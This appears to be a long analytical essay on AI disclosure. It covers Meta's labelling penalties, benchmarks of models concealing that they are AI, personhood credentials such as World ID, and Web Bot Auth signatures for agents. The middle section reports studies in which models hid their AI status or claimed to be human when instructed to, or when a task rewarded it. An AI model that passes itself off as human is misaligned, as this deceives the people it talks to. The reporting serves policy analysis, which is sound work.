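Platforms can impose penalties without going to court. On 31 August 2026, Meta renamed Instagram's "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and began limiting the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person without carrying the label. Android Central's *Is it AI?* reports that the change followed complaints from users who had mistaken such profiles for real people. Creators who merely use AI tools do not need the label.

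On 2 December, Meta extended the penalty to individual posts. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Instagram and Facebook now limit the reach of realistic AI-generated images, video and audio that lack a label, and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook will also restrict Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person without saying so. Enforcement depends on Meta noticing the missing label, and Harrison Dupré is sceptical that it will, because *Futurism* has found Meta repeatedly failing to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Neither rule appears to cover written posts, so an agent that only writes reviews would be unaffected.

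A creator can recover from the penalty by adding the label, or by appealing if Meta has made a mistake. That is fair to people who forgot, but it means a caught operator no longer loses everything, because the agent can go on earning d with a label. Without a further penalty, operators always do better by hiding first and labeling later. The penalty has to be higher by exactly d to have the same effect as before.

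The table shows the smallest penalty that makes labelling worthwhile, again with d = $1 and h = $3. The detection rates are astral100's guesses for three kinds of account on Bluesky.

| Kind of account | Chance of catching it | Penalty needed if a caught agent earns nothing | Penalty needed if it can add a label and carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots that post on a schedule | 90% | None | $0.22 |
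| Accounts that farm likes and replies | 70% | None | $0.86 |
| Agents that hold conversations | 10% | $17 | $18 |

For the first two kinds, Meta's approach might be enough, since a few weeks of reduced reach could easily cost an account that much. For conversational agents, the penalty has to be many times what a successful deception earns. Meta's rule for repeat offenders increases the penalty, but only for operators who cannot open another account.

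### What models do when told to hide

A provider's duty to build in disclosure also depends on whether the underlying AI model complies. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight flagship language models on a benchmark of agent tasks. All eight concealed that they were AIs when the operator told them to. When the operator gave no instruction but the task rewarded passing for human, seven claimed to be human.

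The second result matters more for the law because it means an operator can end up with an undisclosed agent without deciding to deceive anyone. A hotel owner might ask an agent only to "improve our ratings" and never learn that it had claimed to have spent a weekend at the hotel. A law against intentional deception would probably miss that case, and fining the owner would punish someone who didn't know about the deception. The company that sells the agent is better placed to prevent it. Wynne leaves open who should be responsible for closing the gap.

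*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how often models admit to being an AI when asked directly. The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about disclosure, then asked it questions written by real people. The 17 text models clearly disclosed in 8% to 92% of their answers. The remaining answers included evasions and outright claims to be human. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, so a developer can evidently change this behaviour a great deal. But a single instruction to hide that they were AIs lowered even the best models' disclosure rates below 30%.

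The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% against 18% for text). A regulator who tests a product with one or two questions could therefore pass a system that would deceive many customers.

The law also cannot count on people to ask whether they are talking to an AI. When the same researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say next in an ambiguous conversation, only 31% of the replies asked this directly. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a real match. A notice at the start of the conversation would do more to protect people who don't ask than a duty to answer honestly when asked.

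### Operators who will never comply

The usual objection to compulsory disclosure is that the most harmful operators will ignore it, since fraudsters already break the law. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a December 2025 study of romance scams, shows how easily they could hide their use of AI. The researchers instructed three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to keep up a human persona. They then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", repeating each question 20 times. The study reports that no model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

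Defenders of the law reply that it does not need the fraudster's cooperation, because it binds the companies that supply the tools. An inspector can buy a subscription from the company that rents out the hotel owner's agents and see whether the agent identifies itself, instead of having to pick out the agents from 880 unlabelled accounts on the forum. The chance of detection may be close to 100% for a product on open sale, and at that level even a modest fine is enough. Large companies also have assets to seize and a reputation to lose.

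The reply works well for finished products and less well for models. Article 50 applies to AI systems, and the European Commission only encourages developers to build disclosure into the underlying models. A scammer who connects directly to a model and writes the instructions, as the romance-scam researchers did, has built a new system, so the duty to disclose falls mainly on the scammer. The same is true of someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. The AI Act covers foreign providers if people in the EU use the output, but a European regulator is unlikely to collect a fine from an anonymous group abroad.

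Even so, most undisclosed agents may not belong to scammers. Most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had no documented default disclosure, and Wynne's results suggest that many agents would pose as human without being told to. Suppose 50 of the forum's 80 hidden agents are unlabelled only because the product doesn't add a label, and the other 30 belong to operators determined to hide them. If providers obey the law, the 50 get labels without anyone having to track them down. Agents then make up 30 of the 830 unlabelled accounts, or about 1 in 28, compared with 1 in 11 before.

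The 30 agents that remain hidden benefit from the added trust in unlabelled accounts. If that trust raises the value of passing for human from $3 to $4, the forum must catch at least a third of hidden agents, rather than a quarter, for a $5 penalty to deter their operators.

Defenders also argue that the law creates an offence that is easier to prove than fraud. A prosecutor must show in a fraud case that somebody lied for gain and that a victim lost by it, while a missing label is an offence even if nobody has lost anything yet. This is useful against businesses that authorities can identify. In Europe, however, the offence mostly applies to the provider, so it would help little against a hotel owner who rented a compliant agent and removed its label. California's law covers the owner but requires proof of intent.

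Dennett's comparison with money helps explain why the law has trouble here. Governments punish forgers, but they also print notes that are hard to copy, so shopkeepers can check a note's security features instead of relying on forgers to mark their fakes. AI labelling relies on whoever makes the imitation to mark it, which works with law-abiding companies but not with forgers. The online equivalent of a well-made banknote would be a mark that real people carry and AI agents cannot easily obtain.

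## The case for proving who is human

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argued for a credential that lets people prove online that they are human. The paper raised the concern that AI was becoming harder to tell from a person in its writing, its generated faces and voices, and its behaviour on websites. AI was also becoming cheaper, and anyone could download open-weight models, whose use their developers cannot easily monitor. Running a hundred false accounts used to take a room of low-paid workers, and AI removes most of that labour.

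Both trends help liars, and nobody can force a liar to use a label. Adler and colleagues therefore proposed that people who want to be believed carry a mark showing they are human. Labels on text miss agents that only press "like" or repost what real people wrote, but those agents would lack the mark too.

The mark could also help people whom filters mistake for bots. One example in the paper is a man whom an illness left unable to speak fluently and who now makes phone calls in an AI copy of his own voice. Companies that screen out AI callers block him. AI does produce the voice, so he needs some other way to show that a person is on the line.

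Adler and colleagues' proposal assumes that AI can neither pass for a person offline nor break modern cryptography. The second assumption is about mathematics, and AI has become much better at mathematics since 2024. If anyone found a practical weakness in a credential's cryptography, the issuer would have to switch to a different scheme and replace every credential.

### From enrolment to expiry

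Suppose the review forum starts asking its members for a personhood credential. A member first enrols with an issuer, which might be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer has to establish that the applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. Some of the evidence has to come from the physical world, but it can predate the enrolment. A passport, for example, shows that its holder once went through the steps to get it. To catch duplicates, the issuer keeps a record of whom it has enrolled, such as a list of used passport numbers, but it doesn't need to record which credential each person received.

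The member's phone then creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key. The public key can be shared with anyone, because a computer would take far too long to work out the private key from it. The issuer approves one public key per person, either by signing it (attaching a code that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check) or by adding it to a published list of valid keys.

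If members showed the forum their public keys, the forum could compare them with those on a dating site and find the people who use both. The phone therefore sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the member holds a private key matching one of the approved public keys and reveals nothing else.

A toy example shows how someone can prove they know a secret without revealing it. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. The member's private key is 6, and the public key is 2⁶, which leaves 18. The member picks a random number, 4, and sends the forum 2⁴, which is 16. The forum replies with a random challenge, 2. The member answers with 4 + 2 × 6 = 16, and the forum checks that 2¹⁶ and 16 × 18² leave the same remainder, which is 9.

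The forum cannot work out the 6 because it never sees the 4. An impostor without the private key could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible when the numbers are dozens of digits long. This simple version still shows the forum the public key. Ring signatures and some other techniques prove that the private key matches one of the public keys on a list without showing which one.

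The proof alone would let one member open many accounts, because it shows only that somebody on the list is asking. So the phone also calculates a nullifier, a code made from the member's secret and the name of the service. A member's code on the forum is always the same, so the forum can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. The member's code on the dating site is different, and the two sites cannot tell that both codes belong to the same person, even if the issuer helps them. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the phone calculated the code correctly, so members cannot invent new ones.

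Finally, people lose credentials or have them stolen. Adler and colleagues want issuers either to check periodically that the original holder still has the credential or to let it expire after a short time. An issuer that never recorded who got which credential cannot cancel a stolen one, and if it replaces lost ones on request, some people will end up with two. If credentials expire quickly, someone who loses one only has to wait for the next.

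If a member's credential expires and the replacement has a new key, the member's code on the forum changes too. The forum could ask every account for fresh proof after each renewal, which would limit a member with one valid credential to one account. But a banned member could return with a new code unless the issuer carried something over from the old credential.

### The price of a second credential

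Enrolling might take a reviewer half an hour, and it takes the hotel owner just as long, because the owner is a person too. The owner can use their own credential to verify one of the ten agents, and the forum would not detect it. A second credential is meant to be harder to get. For the other nine agents, the owner has to either fool the issuer or steal, buy or rent nine other people's credentials.

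The owner can truthfully claim to be one person at almost no cost and has to pay only to pose as more, just as the animals are penalized only for exaggerating. By Spence's condition, the scheme deters the owner from posing as more people if each extra credential costs more than the $5 an agent brings in.

If only one agent is verified, the hotel's average rises from 3.0 stars to 3.05 instead of 3.4. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, the owner can enrol with each and post three false reviews, raising the average to 3.14.

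Adler and colleagues accept that a verified person may let an agent run the account, and rely on the limit of one credential per person to contain the damage. That makes sense where the harm comes from volume. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation, which they could hardly have done under such a limit. The limit would also help against fake star ratings, repeated free trials and bulk buying of concert tickets. It would help less against a romance scammer, who can do a great deal of harm with one convincing profile, though a scammer banned from the dating site would struggle to open another.

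### How an issuer can tell that someone is new

Government documents can limit how many credentials one person gets, since few people can get two passports. The chip in a modern passport holds data signed by the state, so a private issuer can check it without relying on a photograph. Many identity cards, including American ones, have no such chip, and online checks often depend on a photo or video that AI can fake. British Columbia's government already issues a credential similar to the one Adler and colleagues describe. However, around 850 million people have no official identity document.

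Nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, so biometrics leave out fewer people. Checking for duplicates is much harder than unlocking a phone, because the issuer has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled. On average, the number of false matches a newcomer gets is about the number of people enrolled times the chance that two strangers' scans match by mistake. With 18 million people enrolled and an error rate of one in a million, that makes 18 false matches per newcomer, and the issuer would turn away almost everyone. At one in a billion, it would wrongly turn away about 1.8%. The issuer also has to prevent tampering with the scanners, since a rigged scanner could enrol people who don't exist.

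India has enrolled more than 1.3 billion residents in Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, according to GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers. This suggests biometric enrolment can work on a national scale. But Aadhaar gives each resident a number tied to their name and address, so it would need another layer of cryptography before anyone could use it to prove they were human without revealing anything else.

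Another option is vouching, in which people the system already trusts confirm that a newcomer is real. Vouching is a good way to establish that someone exists, but it often can't show that they are new, because colleagues and neighbours may each vouch in good faith for the same person under different names. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues still see an advantage in it. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, they think human judgement could help to check trusted authorities, which a system built only on those authorities' certificates has no way to do.

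In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford examined "pseudonym parties", a method that doesn't rely on documents or friends. People gather at an agreed place and time, and each leaves with exactly one digital token. They can wear masks, because the organisers only need to count them. If all the parties take place at the same moment, nobody can attend two. However, people have to attend in person, and do so again whenever the tokens expire.

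Banks, universities and employers already know their members and could issue credentials without a new check. But they would limit the number of credentials per person less strictly, since one person may have accounts at four banks. Adler and colleagues suggest that sites reduce this overlap by choosing issuers that serve different groups, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

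### Adding reputation to proof of personhood

A credential that proves only that its holder is a unique person does not show whether that person is honest or has ever stayed at the hotel. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds a second type of credential for this. Trusted authorities issue the first type, personhood credentials, which attest that the holder is unique and can include basic facts such as age or membership of an institution. People issue the second type, verifiable relationship credentials, to one another to record reputation and real-world dealings.

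The framework combines personhood credentials and vouches using zero-knowledge proofs. A reviewer might show that they are one person and that twenty others vouch for them, without revealing who any of them are. Each type of proof makes up for a weakness in the other. On a forum that asks only for vouches, the hotel owner's ten agents can vouch for each other. If the forum counts only vouches from holders of personhood credentials, the owner can supply just one.

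Choudhuri and colleagues also define precisely what a secure system has to do. Cryptographers often describe an imaginary helper that can be trusted to do exactly the right thing, then show that a real protocol does the same job without it. Here the helper would stop anyone from posing as several people, confirm that each participant is a real person, and keep a person's activity in one place separate from their activity in another. The paper gives efficient constructions that meet these requirements. They still depend on the authorities, because if an authority enrols the same person twice, both credentials will pass every check.

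### World ID on Zoom and in banks

World runs the best-known system of this kind. People look into an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs their irises, and receive a credential called World ID on their phone. By the company's own count, reported by SecurityBrief US, World had verified nearly 18 million people in 160 countries by April 2026. The number was 6 million in July 2024 and just over 17 million in January 2026, when the World app had nearly 40 million users, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*. So more than half of those users had not verified at an Orb.

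Eighteen million people is about 0.2% of the world's population. If the forum's 800 human members were typical, about two of them would have a World ID. The forum would lose nearly all its reviewers if it required one. If it only displayed a badge for members who had one, readers would learn almost nothing about the accounts without a badge.

It is less clear how much holders use World ID. World announced in April that people had used it more than 450 million times, but Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* quotes an executive at Tools for Humanity, which develops it, as saying 150 million. The two figures, which may count different things, work out at about 25 and 8 uses per person.

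The April version of World ID moved the credential from a single device to an account that works on several, and its nullifiers work only once so that sites cannot compare them, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Holders can also recover a lost key. The system now has three levels of proof, based on a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that World reserves the name "Proof of Human" for the Orb. A site that accepts the selfie gets much weaker evidence, since AI can already produce convincing selfies.

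Zoom made World's check generally available in October 2026. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that verified people appear on calls with a blue badge, and that Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the financial firms adopting the technology. Firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. The package for banks combines the World ID app, the Zoom check and AgentKit, a tool for AI agents acting on a verified person's behalf (FinWave Japan, 2026, *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表*).

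The Zoom check compares three images: the signed photograph from the person's visit to the Orb, a live selfie taken on their device and the video frame that others on the call can see. It does not analyse the sound. The check has little to do with anonymity, because it is meant to confirm that the caller is the person colleagues expect. A bank already knows its staff and customers, so it does not need a code that hides who they are. These deals show that firms want protection against deepfakes, but they are weak evidence that open forums will adopt anonymous proof that users are human.

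Tinder is a closer match. Its members in Japan, the United States and some other markets can show a badge after visiting an Orb, and for a limited time they also got five free boosts, which push a profile up the local rankings. The boosts are meant to make the trip worthwhile. Biometric Update says World has had difficulty persuading people to look into the Orb. In June 2026, the company was planning to charge apps for verification, keep it free for users and shrink its operations in most countries, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. Fewer Orbs mean longer journeys, and a reviewer who gains $2 from being believed will not cross a city to get a credential, even one that is hard to fake.

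### Exclusion and coercion

Some people cannot get a credential, such as the 850 million without identity documents. Refugees may lose theirs, and older people may find repeated checks confusing. Extra paperwork also deters some people who qualify, which matters a lot if a government uses credentials to screen aid applications.

Adler and colleagues reply that sites can accept several kinds of credential and keep their basic services open to everyone. They add that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for use online, so a well-designed credential might give some of them access to services that now exclude them. They also argue that if AI makes everybody suspicious of strangers, people will be excluded even without credentials. The weak point is the promise to keep proof optional. A site can admit people without proof, but it cannot stop readers from distrusting them, and that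 distrust will grow as proof becomes common.

Coercion is harder to answer. An employer or violent partner can make someone enrol and then keep the phone. Ford argued that digital identity may never be secure against exclusion, theft and coercion, and that people need rights to take part online that don't depend on identity documents. Regular checks are meant to make this kind of control harder, because whoever holds the credential has to bring the real person back each time. Idena, a blockchain project, made its members prove their uniqueness periodically, but *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024) reports that "puppeteers" still paid people to do so and then used their keys.

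### Power and anonymity

An issuer decides who counts as a person. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents and then dismiss their writing as the work of bots. An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and sites would find this very hard to detect because the cryptography hides which key is in use.

Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and, above all, several competing issuers, so that nobody has to rely on one. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* adds that existing standards for digital credentials would help sites handle many issuers. But each additional issuer lets a determined operator verify one more account. A forum might reasonably accept three issuers, as in the hotel example, but accepting thirty would give it little protection.

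Commercial interests complicate the argument. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, whose products make it harder to tell people from software, and he co-founded World, which sells a system for telling them apart. World also has its own cryptocurrency, which gives it a financial relationship with the people it enrols. Adler and two of his co-authors worked at OpenAI, but their paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system, and its authors disagreed about whether to rely on documents, biometrics or vouching.

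The cryptography protects anonymity less than people may assume. It keeps the credential from linking a person's accounts, but sites can still link them through network addresses and browser settings. A dishonest site could ask members to upload a passport "to renew" their credential. The proof also hides a person only among others with the same issuer, so a credential from a small university greatly narrows down who the holder could be. People who don't trust or understand the mathematics may still keep quiet.

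Supporters compare this with the alternative, in which sites ask for a scan of an identity card. In 2024, Chinese authorities proposed a national system linking online activity to legal identities. Compared with that, a code that reveals only that its holder is one person is a considerable improvement, provided that sites do not ask for the identity card as well.

### Regulators and iris scans

Officials have resisted World in many of the countries where it scans irises. The table lists their latest actions, as reported by DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*, Fintech News Singapore and Biometric Update.

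| Place | Latest reported action |
|---|---|
| Thailand | Ordered World in November 2025 to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and stop operating |
| Germany | Regulator ruled against World's handling of iris data in December 2024; World put scanning on hold in July 2025 |
| Philippines | Considering a cease-and-desist order in July 2025 |
| Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong | Ordered World to suspend operations in 2024 |

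Some of these measures may have lapsed or changed since, and governments had lifted a few earlier restrictions by August 2024. The measures apply to one company's handling of irises, so they would not cover a credential based on passports.

World replies that it holds no central database of identities and that anyone can inspect its code. Its foundation has also moved the iris codes, the strings of numbers that World derives from each scan, to secure multi-party computation. This splits each code into pieces held by separate parties, which can together check whether a newcomer has already signed up without any of them seeing a whole code.

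Even if the codes are split, it is still unclear what should happen when someone wants theirs erased. Adler and colleagues suggest that issuers might offer a right to be forgotten, and European law gives people a right to have their data deleted in many circumstances. But the issuer needs the old record to recognise a returning person, so deleting it lets that person enrol again as a newcomer. If the issuer kept no link between scans and credentials, it also cannot cancel the old credential, and a person who enrols again has two until the first expires.

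## The case for agents that sign what they do

Personhood credentials put the burden of proof on people, whereas signing puts it on software, starting with operators who want websites to recognise them. A signature therefore supports an agent's claim that a particular operator runs it, but does little about agents that pose as human.

### Why sites want to know who is calling

A site has to recognise a bot before it can admit, limit or charge it. Many sites still identify bots by the user-agent string, which is easily faked, or by the network address a request comes from. Cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers and keep reassigning them, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). An operator could agree a password with each site, but not if its agent might visit any site on the web.

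Cloudflare proposed the leading signing scheme, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), the company argues that a site's real concern is how a visitor behaves, since sites want some bots and don't want some humans. Search engines and cloud platforms send millions of requests and have little need for privacy, so many of them will accept being identifiable in return for reliable access. Cloudflare would instead have people, and assistants acting for individuals, present anonymous tokens, which might show that the holder has a good history with a site without revealing their identity.

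Money is another motive, since a site can't bill a crawler without knowing whose it is. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots and opened a trial that lets sites charge crawlers by the page.

Honest agents have their own reason to sign, since a signature can help sites tell them apart from abusive bots. A presenter on reCAPTCHA, Google's bot filter, told the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, that filters associate automation with abuse, so agents are "guilty by association" unless sites can give them special treatment. Browserbase, a company that runs remote browsers for agents, compares a signature to a passport, which is useful only where someone accepts it.

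### One signed request

Suppose a translation company (translator.example) runs an agent that reads reviews on the forum (reviews.example). The procedure below follows the draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

The company first creates a key pair, as a member's phone does for a personhood credential. It keeps the private key on its servers and puts the public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed location on translator.example that anyone can read.

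When the agent asks the forum for a page, it adds three headers, which are lines of text sent with the request. The Signature-Agent header gives the address of the company's domain, the Signature-Input header lists what the agent has signed, and the Signature header contains the signature. The table shows what the agent signs in this case.

| Signed item | Value | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
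| Destination | reviews.example | Someone reusing the signature at another site |
| Signature-Agent | translator.example | Someone swapping in another operator's name |
| Created and expires | 12:00 and 12:01 | Someone reusing the signature later |
| Key ID | A fingerprint of the public key | The forum trying the wrong key from the directory |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Someone passing off a signature made for another purpose |

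The arithmetic is close to the toy proof for personhood credentials, in which the private key was 6, the public key was 18 and the forum picked a random challenge. Here the agent calculates the challenge itself. It picks a random number, 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, and puts 16 and the text it is signing through a public recipe with unpredictable results. If the recipe gives 5, the agent's answer is 4 + 5 × 6 = 34, and it sends 16 and 34 as the signature.

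The forum works out the challenge, 5, for itself, then checks that 2³⁴ and 16 × 18⁵ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 2. If someone had altered the signed text in transit, the recipe would give a different challenge, say 3. 16 × 18³ leaves 1 instead of 2, so the check would fail. Ed25519, one of the two signature schemes in the draft's examples, works on the same principle with far larger numbers.

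To get the public key for this check, the forum reads the Signature-Agent header, fetches the directory from translator.example over an encrypted connection and picks the key that matches the fingerprint. It can store the key for later requests, but it must record which domain each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could get the forum to store a key from the impostor's own domain, then use that key to sign requests in the translator's name.

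The forum's check may find the signature valid or invalid, or it may be inconclusive, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an inconclusive result as one clue among others.

The recommended lifetime for a signature is at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for any page on the destination domain, because the minimum signature covers only that domain. An agent can sign the exact page address too, but that still leaves out the body of the request, which contains the text of any review it posts. To vouch for the review, the agent also has to add and sign a fingerprint of that text.

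If a thief steals the private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Sites keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the directory, which can take up to a day with the settings in the draft's sample directory.

### Who signs, and where the standard stands

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. IETF's *WG Action* (2025), which announced the working group, scheduled the specification to be submitted for approval in April 2026. The group did not adopt Meunier and Major's text as a working document until 1 September 2026.

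Some companies have already adopted signatures for agents. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network and lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business among those that sign. Visa and Mastercard built schemes for payments by agents on the same foundation in October 2025. Some of this adoption is limited. According to Rijo, Google signs only a subset of its requests, calls the feature experimental and tells sites to keep checking network addresses by default. Amazon's service for running agents signs with one key for the whole service, so a site cannot use the signature to tell one customer's agent from another's. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys.

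Meta also seems to be testing signed requests. Its assistant Muse browses and shops for people from cloud servers, and until recently it did not identify itself to sites. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at the bot-management company DataDome, noticed that Meta had begun signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026. Meta had not announced the change, and Segura still saw relatively few signed requests. Signing has spread since the end of 2025, when only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index signed its requests, but a site that relied on signatures alone would miss most agents.

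### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching a public key in the translator's directory signed the request. Unless the key or the domain has changed hands, the signer is the same operator as last time. The forum can then limit or block that operator by name, whatever network address its agent uses.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a signature does not settle some questions, including who runs the agent and whether it is benign. The name can mislead, because anyone can register a domain that looks like a famous company's. The signature also isn't tied to the AI model, so if the translation company replaced its model or a hacker altered it, the signatures would look the same.

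The signature also doesn't show whether a person is directing the agent. The IETF group's charter covers authenticating the agent but excludes authenticating its user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) discusses this gap. According to Rijo's (2026) summary, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, a site that sees only the agent still bears the loss when a customer disputes a purchase or someone abuses a password. If a site blocks a popular assistant because one user misbehaves, it also shuts out all the assistant's other users.

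Cloudflare now lets its customers act on a "Hashed User ID", a code that identifies one account using a shared agent, so a shop can block only that account. It has also announced a coalition, whose members it didn't name, to develop open standards for agents that act on someone's behalf. Agents might also carry their user's personhood credential, but people could rent their credentials out.

A missing signature proves nothing about the sender. Most requests have none, and Meunier and Major warn sites not to read the absence as a sign that the sender is a bot, a human or a cheat. The forum could not refuse unsigned requests without shutting out people, whose browsers do not sign them. It can recognise the agent that posts opening hours if that agent signs, but the hotel owner's ten agents will arrive unsigned in what looks like an ordinary browser. The IETF group's charter explicitly leaves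 it to others to tell such bots from people. Some honest operators may also choose not to sign, since a site can use a signature to block an agent as easily as to admit it.

### Proving which software is running

Some researchers want agents to prove more than their operator's name. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine. Hardware can help address this problem.

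Many modern processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's own operating system cannot read or change. Phones use one to protect fingerprint and face recognition data. Through a process called remote attestation, the processor can also show others what software is inside. It calculates a hash of the code and data in the sealed area, a short value that changes completely if any of them change, and signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A website can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that the checker does not have to inspect the machine.

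The agent's signing key should also stay inside the sealed area. Otherwise an operator could keep one approved agent for inspection and use its key to sign another agent's requests. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called CrossGuard that ties each agent's identity to its sealed area. The survey also covers separate work that tries to show which model produced an output, which proof of the running code does not necessarily establish.

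The reliability of an attestation report depends on the chip's design, an up-to-date list of approved software and the manufacturer's honesty, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The report shows that the machine started with the approved software, but not that the agent then behaved well. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes attesting whether the observed actions of agents on shared supercomputers stay within the limits of their authorized jobs.

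*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that goes further into the agent's set-up. The system compares the model, certain tools and a hash of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with the approved versions, and blocks the agent from running if any of them differs. This kind of check could matter for disclosure because an operator would use the system prompt to tell an agent to pass for human. So far the system exists only as a simulation, with no signed reports and no measurement of the machine the agent runs on.

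The forum could require every agent to prove that it runs an approved model with an approved prompt that tells it to disclose that it is an AI. The hotel owner could then no longer swap in a prompt about a lovely weekend at the hotel. But the owner could still ask any model for the same text and post it from an ordinary browser without signing anything. Even the approved agent might not always follow its instructions. Attestation would do more for a company that wants to check its suppliers' agents, because the company can refuse to deal with an agent that offers no proof.

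### The price of a new name

A signature helps against two kinds of lie, but it is far better at stopping one of them, impersonation. Signing costs the real operator almost nothing, while an impostor cannot do it without stealing the key or breaking the cryptography. This makes it the kind of low-cost, honest signal that Lachmann and colleagues described.

The second lie is a false promise to behave. Signing costs good and bad operators the same negligible amount, so a signature alone doesn't distinguish them. The reputation attached to an operator's name might keep it honest, because a site can block the name of an operator that has cheated. That threat is weaker when a new name is cheaper to get.

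Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers meet repeatedly, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everybody can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can freely drop a name and start again under a new one. If established players trusted newcomers fully, a player could cheat, change names and cheat again. Cooperation can survive only if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning they accept worse treatment until they have built a record. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does substantially better while players can change names freely. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, which is the social cost in the title.

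Web Bot Auth keeps names cheap by design. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another, and say their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Changing keys is free but does not change an operator's name, which is its web address. A new domain costs roughly $10 a year, and its owner can create any number of subdomains for free, each of which the protocol counts as a separate name. The forum could block the whole domain, but if a hosting service rents out its subdomains, this would also block unrelated customers.

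Suppose an honest translator earns $2 a week from reading the forum. A scraper poses as a translator, copies every review and sells the copy for $30 before the forum blocks its name. If names are free, the scraper makes $30 each time, and if they cost $10, it still makes $20. If a new name cost more than $30, the scraper would stop, while the translator would recover $30 in 15 weeks. The price is the same for both, but it works because the honest operator has more to gain from staying, as with the hungry chick.

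A name that works on many sites is worth more to a cheat. If 100 forums each had to detect the scraper on their own, it could earn $3,000 from one name. The draft gives sites no way to warn each other, so somebody has to keep a shared record.

In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose that each agent have a published "card". It can give the agent's name, a contact address, its purpose, the number of requests to expect and which of a site's rules for crawlers it obeys. Anyone can host a registry, which is a list of links to such cards. The operator fills in the card, and nearly every field is optional. "Purpose: translation" is therefore cheap talk, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may claim things that are not theirs. A contact address helps a site reach an honest operator whose agent has gone wrong, but a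 dishonest operator can leave it out or give a useless one.

A registry makes a new name harder to get only if its keeper rejects some applicants, as Cloudflare does. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents" as those whose users direct them, whose platform signs their requests and whose conduct complies with Cloudflare's policy. Operators must apply and show a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic dries up, according to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*. An operator that Cloudflare removes cannot meet those requirements again for $10. But small, honest newcomers face the same requirements, and Agent Community objects that one company decides who meets them. It calls the programme both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

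Waiting periods are a simpler form of dues. The forum might let an agent with a new name read only ten pages a day for its first eight weeks. If that made the translator's service worthless in the meantime, the translator would lose $16. A patient scraper would lose much less, because it could register 20 domains in January and use them one after another from March. The wait costs a cheat more if the operator has to use each name during it, for example to carry real traffic or answer complaints, though operators could fake some of that activity.

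Friedman and Resnick also considered names that people can get only once, so that nobody can discard a bad record. A personhood credential comes close to this. Companies are harder to limit this way, since one person can set up several.

### Weaknesses in some of the cryptography

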